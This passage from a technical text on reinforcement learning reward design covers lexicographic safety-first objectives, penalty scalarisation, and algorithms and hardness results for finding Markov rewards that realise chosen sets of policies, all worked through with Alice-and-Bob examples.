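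A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the ordinary reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the combined problem is still convex. In the one-state game, if the bonus equals the entropy of Bob's choice at each step, his best policy plays each move with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If Alice sets a reward of 0.693 for rock and 0 for the others, he plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. This way, she can obtain any mixture that includes all three moves, but she can no longer make it optimal to always play rock, because no move's probability reaches 0.

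Training may still miss the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites a finding by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine that an entropy bonus does not prevent collapse once a policy becomes confident in a suboptimal solution. The paper instead proposes training the model to match a target distribution over answers that depends on their rewards.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats variety as the rational response to not knowing the right reward, and proposes objectives that use a distribution over reward functions. Averaging the possible rewards would not be enough, because the average is just another Markov reward. Suppose one of Bob's three moves is the right answer, with each equally likely. If he answers once, every policy is right a third of the time. But if he draws two answers independently from his policy and needs only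 one to be right, the uniform policy succeeds 5/9 of the time, while a deterministic policy still succeeds a third of the time.

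## Putting safety strictly before reward

Suppose Bob makes a single choice among three actions, and Alice knows the risk of an accident and the expected reward of each.

| Action | Risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 10 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 |

Alice wants as little risk as possible, and she cares about reward only when two policies are equally risky. She therefore ranks A first, B second and C third. This kind of ranking is called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Her ranking also covers stochastic policies, so she now has a complete ordering of policies instead of a division into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

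### A large enough penalty

The obvious way to combine the two measures is to subtract a penalty of L times the risk from the reward. A then gets 1, B gets 10 − 0.01L and C gets 5 − 0.01L. A beats B if L is above 900 and beats C if L is above 400, while B beats C for any L. So if L is above 900, a single reward ranks all three actions in Alice's order, and A is the only optimal policy.

The same approach works in any finite environment if risk, like reward, is a discounted sum. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference in risk between two deterministic policies, and let D be the largest difference in reward between any two. If L is more than D/d, no gain in reward can make up for extra risk, so the penalised reward ranks all deterministic policies as Alice does. In Alice's example, D is 9 and d is 0.01, so D/d is again 900.

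The optimal policies are then exactly the ones Alice ranks highest. They include any stochastic optimal policy, because it only averages optimal deterministic policies that have the same risk and reward.

The argument can fail if Bob has infinitely many actions. Suppose he can drive at any speed v from 0 to 1, with a reward of v and a risk of 0.01v². Alice's ranking puts standing still first. But the best speed under the penalised reward is 50/L, which stays above 0 however large L is. When L is 10,000, for example, the best speed is 0.005.

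*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) studies how large such penalties need to be in a deterministic environment where unsafe states are permanent and give a reward of −C at every step. Suppose the other rewards are between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.9, and an unsafe action leads to disaster within 10 steps. An unsafe policy can collect at most 6.513 before the disaster, and then loses 3.487 × C. A safe policy gets at least 0, so C has to be more than about 1.87 to guarantee that the safe policy ranks higher. If the disaster can take 50 steps to arrive, C has to be more than about 193.

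*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise the chance of reaching unsafe states, on the grounds that designers can't be expected to set one by hand for every task. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that in their setting a finite penalty that enforces safety always exists, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. They add that the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute.

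Choosing an enormous penalty to be safe can make learning much slower. Suppose Alice penalizes Bob by L whenever an accident actually happens. With L at 10,000, the results of B and C each have a standard deviation of about 1,000, but B is better by only 5 on average. Bob needs roughly 300,000 trials of each action to be reasonably sure that B is better. With L at 1,000, he needs only about 3,000.

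### Mixtures in the wrong order

The penalised reward goes wrong when Bob mixes actions. Compare a policy that plays C half the time with one that plays B slightly more than half the time, where both play A otherwise. The policy with B is riskier, so Alice ranks it lower. With L at 10,000, the values are:

| Policy | Risk | Reward | Reward − 10,000 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| C 50%, A 50% | 0.0050 | 3.00 | −47.00 |
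| B 52%, A 48% | 0.0052 | 5.68 | −46.32 |
| B 53%, A 47% | 0.0053 | 5.77 | −47.23 |

The penalised reward ranks the 52% policy above the one with C, contrary to Alice's order, but it gets the 53% policy right.

In general, if Bob plays B with probability 0.5 + x, his penalised value minus that of the policy with C is

2.5 − (0.01L − 9) × x.

When L is 10,000, this is positive if x is less than 2.5/91, or about 0.027. Raising L to 1,000,000 lowers the threshold to 0.00025, but no finite L lowers it to 0. If L is 900 or less, A is no longer the only optimal policy.

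Alice can't avoid the problem by choosing the three rewards differently. Any rewards that rank B above C are the same as "reward minus L times risk" for some L, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, which don't affect the ranking. So no Markov reward gives Alice's full ordering.

The reason is that start value changes gradually with Bob's probabilities, whereas Alice's ranking can reverse abruptly. When B and C are equally likely, B's higher reward determines her ranking, but once B is even slightly more likely, its higher risk does.

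This example depends on action C. If Bob could choose only between A and B, less risk would always mean less reward. No two policies would be equally risky, so Alice would never need to break a tie, and any L above 900 would reproduce her whole ordering.

Curved objectives, such as the entropy in the previous section, can't produce this ranking either. Subramani and colleagues proved that for some lexicographic orderings, no function that gives each policy a single number can rank the policies correctly. Their argument applies here. At every level of risk above 0 and up to 0.01, Bob has policies with different rewards, so their scores would span an interval. Intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, because less risk always has to score higher. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that is in no other interval. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably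 many levels of risk, so no such function exists.

### Only weighted sums can work

Combining several rewards into one is called scalarisation. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses "scalarisation function" for any function that turns a policy's several values into one number. Skalse and Abate ask more specifically for a single Markov reward that ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, exactly as the original objective does.

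By their Theorem 1, if such a reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also works. So if no choice of weights gives Alice's ordering, no Markov reward does.

The proof starts from policies that have the same start value under each of Alice's rewards. Her objective depends only on those values, so it ranks these policies equally, and the single reward must too. Any change in the visitation vector that leaves the value under each of her rewards unchanged must therefore also leave the value under the single reward unchanged. By linear algebra, the single reward is then a weighted sum of hers, apart from differences that add the same amount to every policy's value.

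One lemma in the paper's proof is slightly wrong. It describes the set of visitation vectors as open, meaning that one can move a little way in any direction from any point without leaving the set. This is false at the corners, which correspond to deterministic policies. But the proof needs only one point with this property, and any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability provides one.

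Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining people's preferences. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The reinforcement learning version needed its own proof because policies can't produce every possible lottery over what happens in an environment.

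The theorem's corollaries cover several common objectives:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the most important reward, using the next to break ties | All rewards that distinguish policies rank them alike or in exact reverse |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the start values | One reward always has the lowest start value |
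| Constraint | By one reward until it reaches a minimum, then by another | Both rewards rank policies alike, or the minimum makes no difference |
| Counting thresholds | By how many minimum levels they reach | No level separates any policies |

The max-min exceptions should also include cases where all the rewards rank policies the same way. For example, suppose a policy's start value under the first of two rewards is always twice its start value under the second. The second value is lower when both are positive, and the first is lower when both are negative. Neither reward always gives the lower value, but either one alone produces the max-min ordering.

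### Does the whole ordering matter?

Skalse and Abate require a reward to match the whole ordering of policies because real training rarely finds the optimum. But this standard treats small and large failures alike. In the constraint version of the case, Alice wants the highest reward with a risk of at most 0.005. The best policy plays A half the time and B the other half, for a reward of 5.5. No Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one, because it's an average of A and B. This failure is at the top of the ranking, so it would affect even a perfect maximiser.

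The lexicographic failure is much milder. A riskier policy can rank above a safer one only if its extra reward is at least L times its extra risk. Rewards in this case differ by at most 9, so setting L to 10,000 limits mistakes to pairs of policies whose risks differ by less than 0.0009. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer might lose by approximating several rewards with one. Here Alice can make the loss as small as she likes by raising L, although the larger penalty may slow Bob's learning.

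The approximation still doesn't express the preference of someone who would refuse even a tiny increase in risk, however large the gain in reward. That preference is very unusual, and the question remains what kind of reward would express it.

### The safety-first axiom

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from preferences and works out what form the reward must take. It supposes that one outcome, called unsafe, is unacceptably bad. Under its "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any lottery over safe outcomes.

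Assigning each outcome a single number can't satisfy this axiom if some safe outcomes are better than others. Suppose two safe outcomes are worth 5 and 10, and an accident is worth −1,000,000. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident then lowers the expected value of the better outcome from 10 to about 9. This is still more than the 5 from the completely safe alternative, so the axiom fails. If the accident is made worse, a smaller probability gives the same counterexample. In utility theory, the axiom violates continuity, the assumption that rules out infinitely bad outcomes.

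Shakerinava and colleagues assume the other standard axioms, but continuity only among safe outcomes, and prove that two numbers per outcome are enough to represent Alice's preferences. A safe outcome gets 0 as its first number and an ordinary utility as its second. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). Alice compares the expected first numbers, and compares the expected second numbers only if the first are equal. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity lead to lexicographic lists of numbers, but his theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be.

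Safety First directly compares a risky lottery only with a completely safe one, but together with the independence axiom it also ranks two risky lotteries. Suppose one has a 1% chance of an accident and the other a 2% chance. The independence axiom lets us remove the 1% chance they share without changing the preference. This leaves a completely safe lottery and one with about a 1% chance of an accident. Safety First implies that the safe one is preferred, so the original lottery with the 1% chance is preferred too.

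In the case at the start of this section, if rewards count only when there is no accident, A gets (0, 1), B gets (−0.01, 10) and C gets (−0.01, 5). The mixtures are also ranked correctly. Playing C half the time and A otherwise gives (−0.005, 3), which ranks above the (−0.0052, 5.68) from playing B 52% of the time and A otherwise.

Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that, when Bob acts repeatedly, earlier events don't change preferences about later ones. An unsafe event then ends the run with (−1, 0), and any reward collected before it no longer counts. If Bob earns 5 twice and then has an accident, the run is just as bad as if the accident had happened at the first step. This follows from the single level of disaster, but it might not suit a designer who thinks some accidents are worse than others.

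### Why Bob needs no coin tosses

Although Bob's reward is now a pair of numbers, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every state at once. In constrained problems, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the example with a risk limit of 0.005, and a memoryless policy that is best from one start state may not be best from another.

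The theorem assumes that every part of the reward is discounted, so it doesn't cover the safety-first reward, which leaves the probability of an accident undiscounted. Discounting that probability would satisfy the assumption but change what "safety first" means. With a discount of 0.9, an accident that is certain to happen after 50 steps would count the same as about a 0.5% chance of an accident now, so Bob would prefer it to a 1% chance now.

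The conclusion holds even if the risk is not discounted. The proof uses the lists of allowed actions from the section on single policies. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from state s, with V equal to 1 once an accident has happened. The list for each state contains the actions for which the expected V of the next state equals V(s), and there is always at least one.

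If Bob keeps to these lists, the expected V stays the same at every step. The probability that he has had an accident by a given step can't be higher than the expected V at that step, because V is 1 after an accident and never negative. His total risk is therefore no higher than V in the state where he began, which is the lowest risk possible from that state. If he takes an action that isn't on a state's list, his risk from that state is higher than it needs to be.

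Once we remove the actions that aren't allowed, all remaining policies are equally safe from any state, so only reward is left to maximise. This is an ordinary problem with a single Markov reward, because the chance of staying safe after each action no longer depends on what Bob does later. If later rewards are discounted, each state again has a list of best actions. Any deterministic policy that keeps to these shorter lists is at the top of Alice's ranking from every state.

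### When one reward is enough

The proof also gives a single reward that makes the top policies, and no others, optimal from every state. It is the 0/−1 reward for the final lists, because the top policies are exactly those that keep to these lists. This holds in every finite environment, even though the risk isn't discounted.

Shakerinava and colleagues concede that simpler scalar rewards may be enough for a specific task if the environment is known and fixed. But they aim to specify goals independently of the environment, and two numbers have a clear advantage for that. If B's risk were 0.001 instead of 0.01, Alice would need a penalty of more than 9,000 instead of 900. If she doesn't know how small the risk might be, no finite penalty is certain to be large enough. The 0/−1 reward also transfers badly, as noted earlier. With a two-part reward, Alice assigns −1 to an accident once and can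 use the same specification wherever Bob works.

However, strict priority makes reward irrelevant unless risks are exactly equal. If B's risk were 0.010001, Alice would have to prefer C, which earns half as much, to avoid one extra accident in a million choices. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. The problem is worse when risks are estimated, because two estimates are rarely identical even when the true risks are.

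Practical methods therefore often relax the priority. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues that pursues less important objectives while allowing a specified loss in more important ones. This brings back some of the trade-off that Alice wanted to exclude. If she tolerates an overall risk of 0.005 in the three-action case and Bob may randomise, he'll play B half the time, just as in the constrained problem.

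Other methods keep the strict order. *LPPG-RL* (2025) trains an agent on objectives in order of priority. It does this because adding the objectives together ignores their order, and unordered constraints can leave no feasible policy when they conflict. Even a method that eventually learns the right priority may cause accidents while it is learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that the lexicographic algorithms of Joar Skalse and colleagues converge under stated assumptions but don't guarantee safety during learning.

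Alice can also enforce safety outside the reward by masking, which removes unsafe actions before Bob chooses. Bob then learns from an ordinary reward which of the remaining actions to take. If Alice knows which actions minimise risk in each state, masking the others directly imposes the first set of lists in the proof, so she needs no penalty.

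## Computing a reward for a chosen set of policies

In small environments, Alice can find a suitable reward by hand or by drawing a picture. For larger ones, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable deterministic policies. It either returns a reward that realises the set or shows that no Markov reward does.

### The linear program

The algorithm begins with the visitation vectors. For a given policy, the discounted visits to the states satisfy one linear equation per state:

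visits to s = (1 if s is the start state, otherwise 0) + γ × (sum over s′ of visits to s′ × probability of moving from s′ to s).

In the two-state loop, for example, visits to s0 equal 1 + 0.9 × visits to s1, and visits to s1 equal 0.9 × visits to s0. Solving these equations gives 5.263 and 4.737, as before.

The algorithm then lists every rejected policy that differs from some accepted policy in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe. With the vectors for the accepted and fringe policies in hand, every start value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so a linear program can search for them. For exact realisation, it looks for rewards and a margin ε such that

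start value of each accepted policy = start value of the first accepted policy,

start value of each fringe policy + ε ≤ start value of the first accepted policy,

and it makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards realise the set. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

The published pseudocode omits a limit on the size of the rewards, which the program needs. If some reward function gives a margin of 1, multiplying it by 1,000 gives a margin of 1,000, so there is no largest margin and a solver would report that the problem is unbounded. Alice can fix this by requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1. This doesn't rule out any set of policies, because she can scale any reward function down until it fits.

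Suppose she accepts p11 and p12 in the loop. The fringe consists of p21, which differs from p11 only in s0, and p22, which differs from p12 only in s0. The equation makes the two rewards in s1 equal, and both inequalities then reduce to

ε ≤ 5.263 × (R(s0, a1) − R(s0, a2)).

The largest margin is 10.526, with rewards of 1 for a1 and −1 for a2 in s0.

For the different-actions set, the fringe is p11 and p22. As shown earlier, their average start value always equals that of p12 and p21, so they can't both fall below the value that p12 and p21 share, and the largest ε is 0. Abel and colleagues suggest treating such a result as a sign that the state may leave out something the task depends on, which here is Bob's previous action.

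For threshold realisation, the accepted policies needn't have equal values, so the program compares each of them with each fringe policy. Alice can shorten the program by adding an unknown threshold c and requiring accepted policies to have values of at least c and fringe policies to have values of at most c − ε. For "anything but p22", this gives a margin of 9.474, with a reward of 1 for a1 and −1 for a2 in both states.

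### Why the fringe is enough

The fringe can be a very small fraction of the policies Alice rejects. The robot that has to go round an obstacle on a ring of eight squares, with four actions in each square, has 65,536 deterministic policies. The clockwise and counterclockwise policies have 48 fringe policies between them, and the program leaves out the other 65,486 rejected policies.

Abel and colleagues justify this by following paths of improving policies. They assume that each improvement raises the start value and that all the paths end at the same optimal policy. But an improvement may change only what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, which leaves his start value the same, and several policies may be optimal. The following version allows for both cases.

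If a policy is suboptimal from some state, changing its action in a single state can make it better from that state and no worse from any other. Repeating such changes produces a path of policies. The path never returns to an earlier policy, so it ends at one that is optimal from every state. The start value never falls along the path, though it may stay the same.

Suppose that a reward gives every accepted policy a higher start value than every fringe policy. Then a path that begins at an accepted policy can't leave the accepted set. The first rejected policy on it would be a fringe policy with a start value at least as high as that of the accepted policy just before it, which the constraints forbid. Alice therefore accepts some policy p that is optimal from every state.

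Alice also accepts every other policy that is optimal from every state. Let q be such a policy. All the actions of p and q have a shortfall of 0, so if we change p into q one state at a time, every policy along the way is also optimal. If Alice rejected any of them, the first one she rejected would be a fringe policy with the highest possible start value, and the constraints forbid this too.

Finally, the path from any rejected policy b ends at a policy that Alice accepts, so at some point it steps from a rejected policy f to an accepted one. Then f is a fringe policy, and b's start value is no higher than f's. Every accepted policy has a higher start value than f, and therefore than b.

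The shortcut depends on Alice rejecting everything she doesn't accept, so it doesn't apply to Miura's lists, which may leave some policies unclassified. Suppose Alice accepts p12 and p21, rejects p11 and has no opinion about p22. A reward of 1 for every a2 then works, because it gives the accepted policies values of 4.737 and 5.263 and p11 a value of 0. Policy p22 has a value of 10, which is allowed because Alice has no opinion about it. For such lists, the program has to compare the accepted policies with the listed bad ones directly.

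### Realisable sets are connected

The proof also shows that if a Markov reward realises a set of policies, even with a threshold, Alice can get from any accepted policy to any other by changing the policy in one state at a time, without passing through a rejected policy. Any accepted policy can be improved in this way until it is optimal, and changes of the same kind connect the optimal policies to each other without leaving the set.

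This gives Alice a quick test that doesn't use visitation vectors. One special case is the earlier result that she can't realise a pair of policies that differ in two or more states.

Connectedness also helps with training. If Bob learns by changing his policy in one state at a time and never lets its start value fall, then every policy after his first acceptable one is also acceptable.

A connected set may still have no suitable reward, so Alice still needs the linear program to check. For example, if the loop has three states, which Bob visits in a fixed cycle, Alice might accept p111, p112, p122 and p222. Each policy in this list differs from the next in one state, so the set is connected. But p111 and p222 have the same average visitation vector as p121 and p212, which Alice rejects, because each pair takes both actions once in every state. Any reward therefore gives the two pairs the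 same average value, and no threshold can separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones.

### What "polynomial time" measures

Abel and colleagues prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a power of the input size. The input includes the list of acceptable policies, which can be enormous.

Each policy has (number of states) × (number of actions − 1) neighbours that differ from it in one state. The fringe is therefore at most that many times as long as Alice's list. The paper's bound, the number of actions times the length of the list, omits the number of states. With four states and three actions, a single accepted policy has eight fringe policies, more than the three that the paper's bound allows. The correction doesn't affect the theorem, because the fringe still grows only polynomially.

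The length of Alice's list is a bigger concern. In a loop with 20 states and two actions, "anything but this one policy" means listing 1,048,575 policies. For threshold realisation, she can run the program on the rejected policies instead and reverse the sign of the reward, which turns the ranking upside down. Her list then has only one policy, with 20 neighbours. This doesn't work for exact realisation, which requires the accepted policies to tie but not the rejected ones.

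If about half of all policies are acceptable, both lists are long. Alice then needs a shorter description of the set, such as a list of allowed actions for each state. She can write the 0/−1 reward from that list without solving a linear program.

### Asking for comparisons instead

Alice may find it easier to compare particular outcomes than to list policies. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a method for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer breaks a task into measurable outcomes, such as the duration and cost of a car journey. The reward is a weighted sum of these outcomes, and the designer's preferences between pairs of hypothetical journeys determine the weights.

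Each answer gives a linear inequality on the weights, as in Abel and colleagues' program. If Alice prefers one journey to another, the weighted difference between their outcomes can't be negative, which rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The method chooses each question so that its plane cuts through the middle of the region of weights that remain. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes and to the logarithm of the required precision, so making the weights ten times as precise adds a fixed number of questions per outcome.

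Shi and Knox point out that the answers never conflict, because every plane passes through the remaining region and leaves some weights on either side. For the same reason, the method can't detect when no weights fit Alice's preferences. Suppose she wants Bob to use a2 exactly once in the first two steps of the two-state loop, and the outcomes are his uses of a2 in s0 and in s1. She says that using a2 only in s1 is better than not using it at all, so a2 in s1 gets a positive weight. She would also say that using a2 only in s0 is better than using it in both states, which requires a negative weight on a2 in s1. But she is never asked to make this second comparison, because both comparisons involve the same difference in outcomes, one more use of a2 in s1. If she also says that using a2 only in s0 is better than not using it at all, the resulting reward ranks using it in both states highest,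 although she wants Bob to use it only once.

Abel and colleagues' program for trajectory orderings would find the conflict, because Alice supplies all her comparisons at once and each becomes a constraint. Asking Alice fewer questions is easier for her but relies on her preferences fitting a weighted sum.

### Rewards of only 0 and 1

The linear program must allow fractional rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in the section on several rewards. The theorem applies to orderings of policies, not acceptable sets, and to rewards that depend on the next state.

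The proof turns logic puzzles into reward problems. Bob makes a single choice, which leads at random to one of several final states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Two of his actions each lead to a fixed final state. Alice ranks one of these actions above the other, so the higher-ranked action must lead to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. These two rewards serve as reference points.

Each variable in the puzzle gets two final states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to each with probability 1/2. Alice ranks this action strictly between the two reference actions. Its expected reward must therefore be 1/2, so exactly one of the two final states has a reward of 1.

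A condition such as "x or y or z" is represented by an action that leads to the "true" states of x, y and z with equal probability. Alice ranks this action above the reference action, which has a reward of 0, so at least one of the three states must have a reward of 1. A reward that satisfies all her comparisons therefore solves the puzzle, and any solution to the puzzle gives such a reward.

The printed proof has an error in how it handles conditions such as "not x or not y or not z". It uses the three "false" states but ranks the action below the reference action that gets 1, which requires only that at least one of the three variables be true. Making every variable true would then satisfy all the comparisons, even when the puzzle has no solution. Ranking the action above the reference action that gets 0 corrects the proof.

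The difficulty disappears if rewards can be fractions, because Alice can then give 1/2 to both final states of every variable. This satisfies all the comparisons, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The hardness result therefore matters mainly when feedback is yes or no, such as pass or fail on a test.

### Changing an existing reward cheaply

The problem can also become hard if Alice has to stay close to an existing reward. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of a change by the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards. The designer lists the admissible actions for each state and wants the smallest change that makes every near-optimal policy take only admissible actions in the states it reaches.

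The 0/−1 reward, scaled up if necessary, solves the problem when the cost is left out. Including the cost makes the problem NP-hard, even to approximate. The proof uses exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the given groups of three cover every item exactly once. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast method can always come within a factor of about the square root of the number of state–action pairs, which is about 100 for 10,000 pairs.

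The problem is hard largely because the designer must choose which admissible policy to favour, and there may be exponentially many. The reward in one state also affects how attractive it is to go there from other states. If actions don't affect where the agent goes next, the designer can treat each state separately, and Banihashem and colleagues give a formula for the smallest change to the reward that favours one admissible policy.

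The two-state loop is such an environment. Suppose the existing reward gives 1 for a2 in s0 and 0 for everything else, but Alice wants Bob to take a1 in s0. Bob may choose any policy whose start value is less than 1 below the best. Since he makes 5.263 discounted visits to s0, the reward for a1 there has to exceed the reward for a2 by 1/5.263 = 0.19. The smallest change that achieves this raises a1 from 0 to 0.595 and lowers a2 from 1 to 0.405, which puts the new reward at a Euclidean distance of 0.841 from the existing one.

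For other environments, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search that starts from the best admissible policy and looks for one that can be favoured with a smaller change to the reward. In one test, three goals originally gave rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the first was inadmissible. The search produced a reward that led the agent to the goal worth 5, because leading it to the goal worth 10 required a larger change. The combined score is the size of the change minus the agent's performance under the original reward, so lower is better. This solution scored 3.82, while favouring the best admissible policy scored 14.96. The result depends on how much weight the designer gives to performance.

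### How many sets have a reward?

In the test mentioned earlier, Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on 200 random sets of policies per setting to estimate how often a suitable reward exists. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the policies in each set differed.

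In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the sets got larger and as the policies within them became more different from each other. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

If every policy reaches every state, we can calculate some of these shares exactly. As noted earlier, with four states and three actions, only 324 of the 3,240 pairs of policies differ in a single state, and Alice can't realise the other pairs even with a threshold. She can realise each of the 324 exactly by allowing two actions in the state where the policies differ and one in every other state, so the share is 10% under either definition.

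For exact realisation, counting the possible lists of allowed actions gives the shares for other sizes:

| Policies in the set | Possible sets | Exactly realisable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 3 | 85,320 | 108 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 1,663,740 | 486 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 25,621,596 | 0 | 0% |

No set of five is exactly realisable, because the size of a realisable set is the product of the lengths of its lists, and no product of 1s, 2s and 3s equals 5. Threshold realisation is less restrictive for sets of three or more. Of the 85,320 sets of three, 2,052 are connected, so at most 2.4% have a threshold reward.

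Connectedness also explains the effect of spreading the policies out. Abel and colleagues varied the spread by starting from one policy and tossing a weighted coin for each state to decide whether to replace its action with a random one. Suppose they made a second policy this way, drawing replacements from all three actions. If the chance of replacement is 10%, the two policies are identical or differ in only one state 98% of the time. If every action is replaced, this falls to 11%. In an environment where every policy reaches every state, these are also the percentages of such pairs that have a reward.

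The appendix gives two incompatible accounts of the set sizes. In one, sets contained two policies unless otherwise specified. In the other, Abel and colleagues first drew a size at random between 1 and the total number of policies, which is 81 in the standard environment. The expected share of realisable sets depends on which account is correct. If every policy reaches every state, 10% of pairs are exactly realisable, whereas the average share over all sizes from 1 to 81 is about 2.6%, almost all of it from sets of one policy and the set of all 81. The gap that Abel and colleagues found between exact and threshold realisation also can't come from pairs in such an environment, because the same share of pairs is realisable in both senses.

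### Learning from a computed reward

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the algorithm had designed. Abel and colleagues used the four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire. The agent moved in its intended direction 65% of the time and slipped sideways the remaining 35%.

They accepted two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire keeps trying to move at right angles to the direction it needs until a slip carries it the right way. The agent then can't step into the fire, but a slip in the needed direction has a probability of only 17.5%, so it takes 5.7 attempts on average.

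Abel and colleagues ran Q-learning 50 times with the designed reward and 50 times with an ordinary reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. Each run had 250 episodes of ten steps. After every episode, they measured how closely the agent's current policy matched either accepted policy in the states the agent would reach.

With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an accepted policy. With the ordinary reward, its match to the accepted policies stayed slightly lower, even at the end. Abel and colleagues note that this doesn't make the ordinary reward worse, because that reward favours different policies. The designed reward also had a large advantage, since Alice had to know two complete solutions before the algorithm could produce it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a computed reward, but it tests only one small grid.

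### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know exactly which environment Bob will be in. If she has a finite list of possible environments with the same states and actions, she can combine their constraints into one linear program. The constraints differ only in their visitation vectors, because the fringe depends only on which actions the policies take and so is the same for every environment.

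Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward works for all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with two three-state environments. From s0, either action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. In the first environment, when Bob is in s1 or s2, a1 keeps him there and a2 moves him to the other. In the second, these effects are reversed. Alice wants a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, and doesn't care what Bob does in s0.

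The proof allows rewards that depend only on the state. In the first environment, Alice's policies take Bob to s1 and keep him there, so she needs a higher reward for s1 than for s2. In the second, they take him to s2 and keep him there, so she needs a higher reward for s2 than for s1.

If the reward can also depend on the action, she can give 1 for a1 in s1, 1 for a2 in s2 and 0 for everything else. The table compares this with a state-only reward of 1 for s1, −1 for s2 and 0 for s0, using a discount of 0.95:

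| Action in s1, action in s2 | State-only reward, first environment | State-only reward, second environment | State–action reward, either environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 (accepted) | 18.05 | −18.05 | 19 |
| a1, a1 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| a2, a2 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| a2, a1 | −18.05 | 18.05 | 0 |

For many sets, Alice does not need to know precisely which environment Bob will be in, although Abel and colleagues conclude that she does. The 0/−1 reward that Skalse and Abate use depends only on the lists of allowed actions, not on the transitions. If every policy reaches every state in all the environments, a set that Alice can exactly realise in one of them has such lists, so the same reward realises it in all of them.

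Abel and colleagues only suspected that similar counterexamples exist when rewards can depend on actions. Such counterexamples do exist for threshold realisation. Suppose a robot looks after three doors and can close or leave open whichever one it is at. At every step, including the first, it is at a random door, whatever it did before. There are three possible buildings, and in each a different door comes up 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. Alice accepts every policy that closes at least two of the doors.

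With a discount of 0.9, the robot makes 6 discounted visits to the busy door and 2 to each of the others. If Alice knows the building, she can give a reward of 1 for closing the busy door, 3 for closing either of the others and 0 for leaving a door open. Each door a policy closes then adds 6 to its start value, so a threshold of 12 works.

Now suppose she needs one reward for all three buildings. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the extra reward for closing each door instead of leaving it open. When door 1 is busy, closing doors 2 and 3 has to beat closing only door 1, so 2 × d2 + 2 × d3 has to be more than 6 × d1. The other buildings give the same condition with the doors exchanged. Adding the three conditions gives

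4 × (d1 + d2 + d3) > 6 × (d1 + d2 + d3),

so the sum of the extra rewards has to be negative. But closing all three doors also has to beat closing none in every building, and adding those conditions makes the sum positive. No state–action reward can do both.

A reward that also depends on the next state can match, on average, the rewards Alice would have chosen if she had known the building. She gives −1 for closing a door if the robot is at the same door on the next step, 4 if it is at a different one, and 0 for leaving a door open. Closing the busy door then gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1 on average, and closing either of the others gets 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 4 = 3. The next state matters here, unlike in a single known environment, because the robot's movements reveal which door is busy.

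## Rewards that depend on what happened earlier

Alice can convey the different-actions task with a single reward if it may depend on Bob's previous action. She gives him 1 whenever his action in s1 differs from the one he has just taken in s0, and 0 otherwise. Under the accepted policies, p12 and p21, Bob receives 1 on every visit to s1, for a discounted total of 4.737, while under the rejected policies, p11 and p22, he receives 0. This reward therefore realises the task exactly.

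No Markov reward can do this, because every Markov reward gives the two pairs the same average value. That argument relies on a2 in s1 having one fixed reward, so it doesn't apply here, where a2 in s1 earns 1 after a1 and 0 after a2.

### Putting the memory into the state

The reward has to depend on which action Bob took in s0, which takes one bit of memory. Alice can store that bit by splitting s1 into two states. Action a1 in s0 now leads to "s1 after a1", a2 leads to "s1 after a2", and both new states lead back to s0.

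| State | Reward for a1 | Reward for a2 |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0 |
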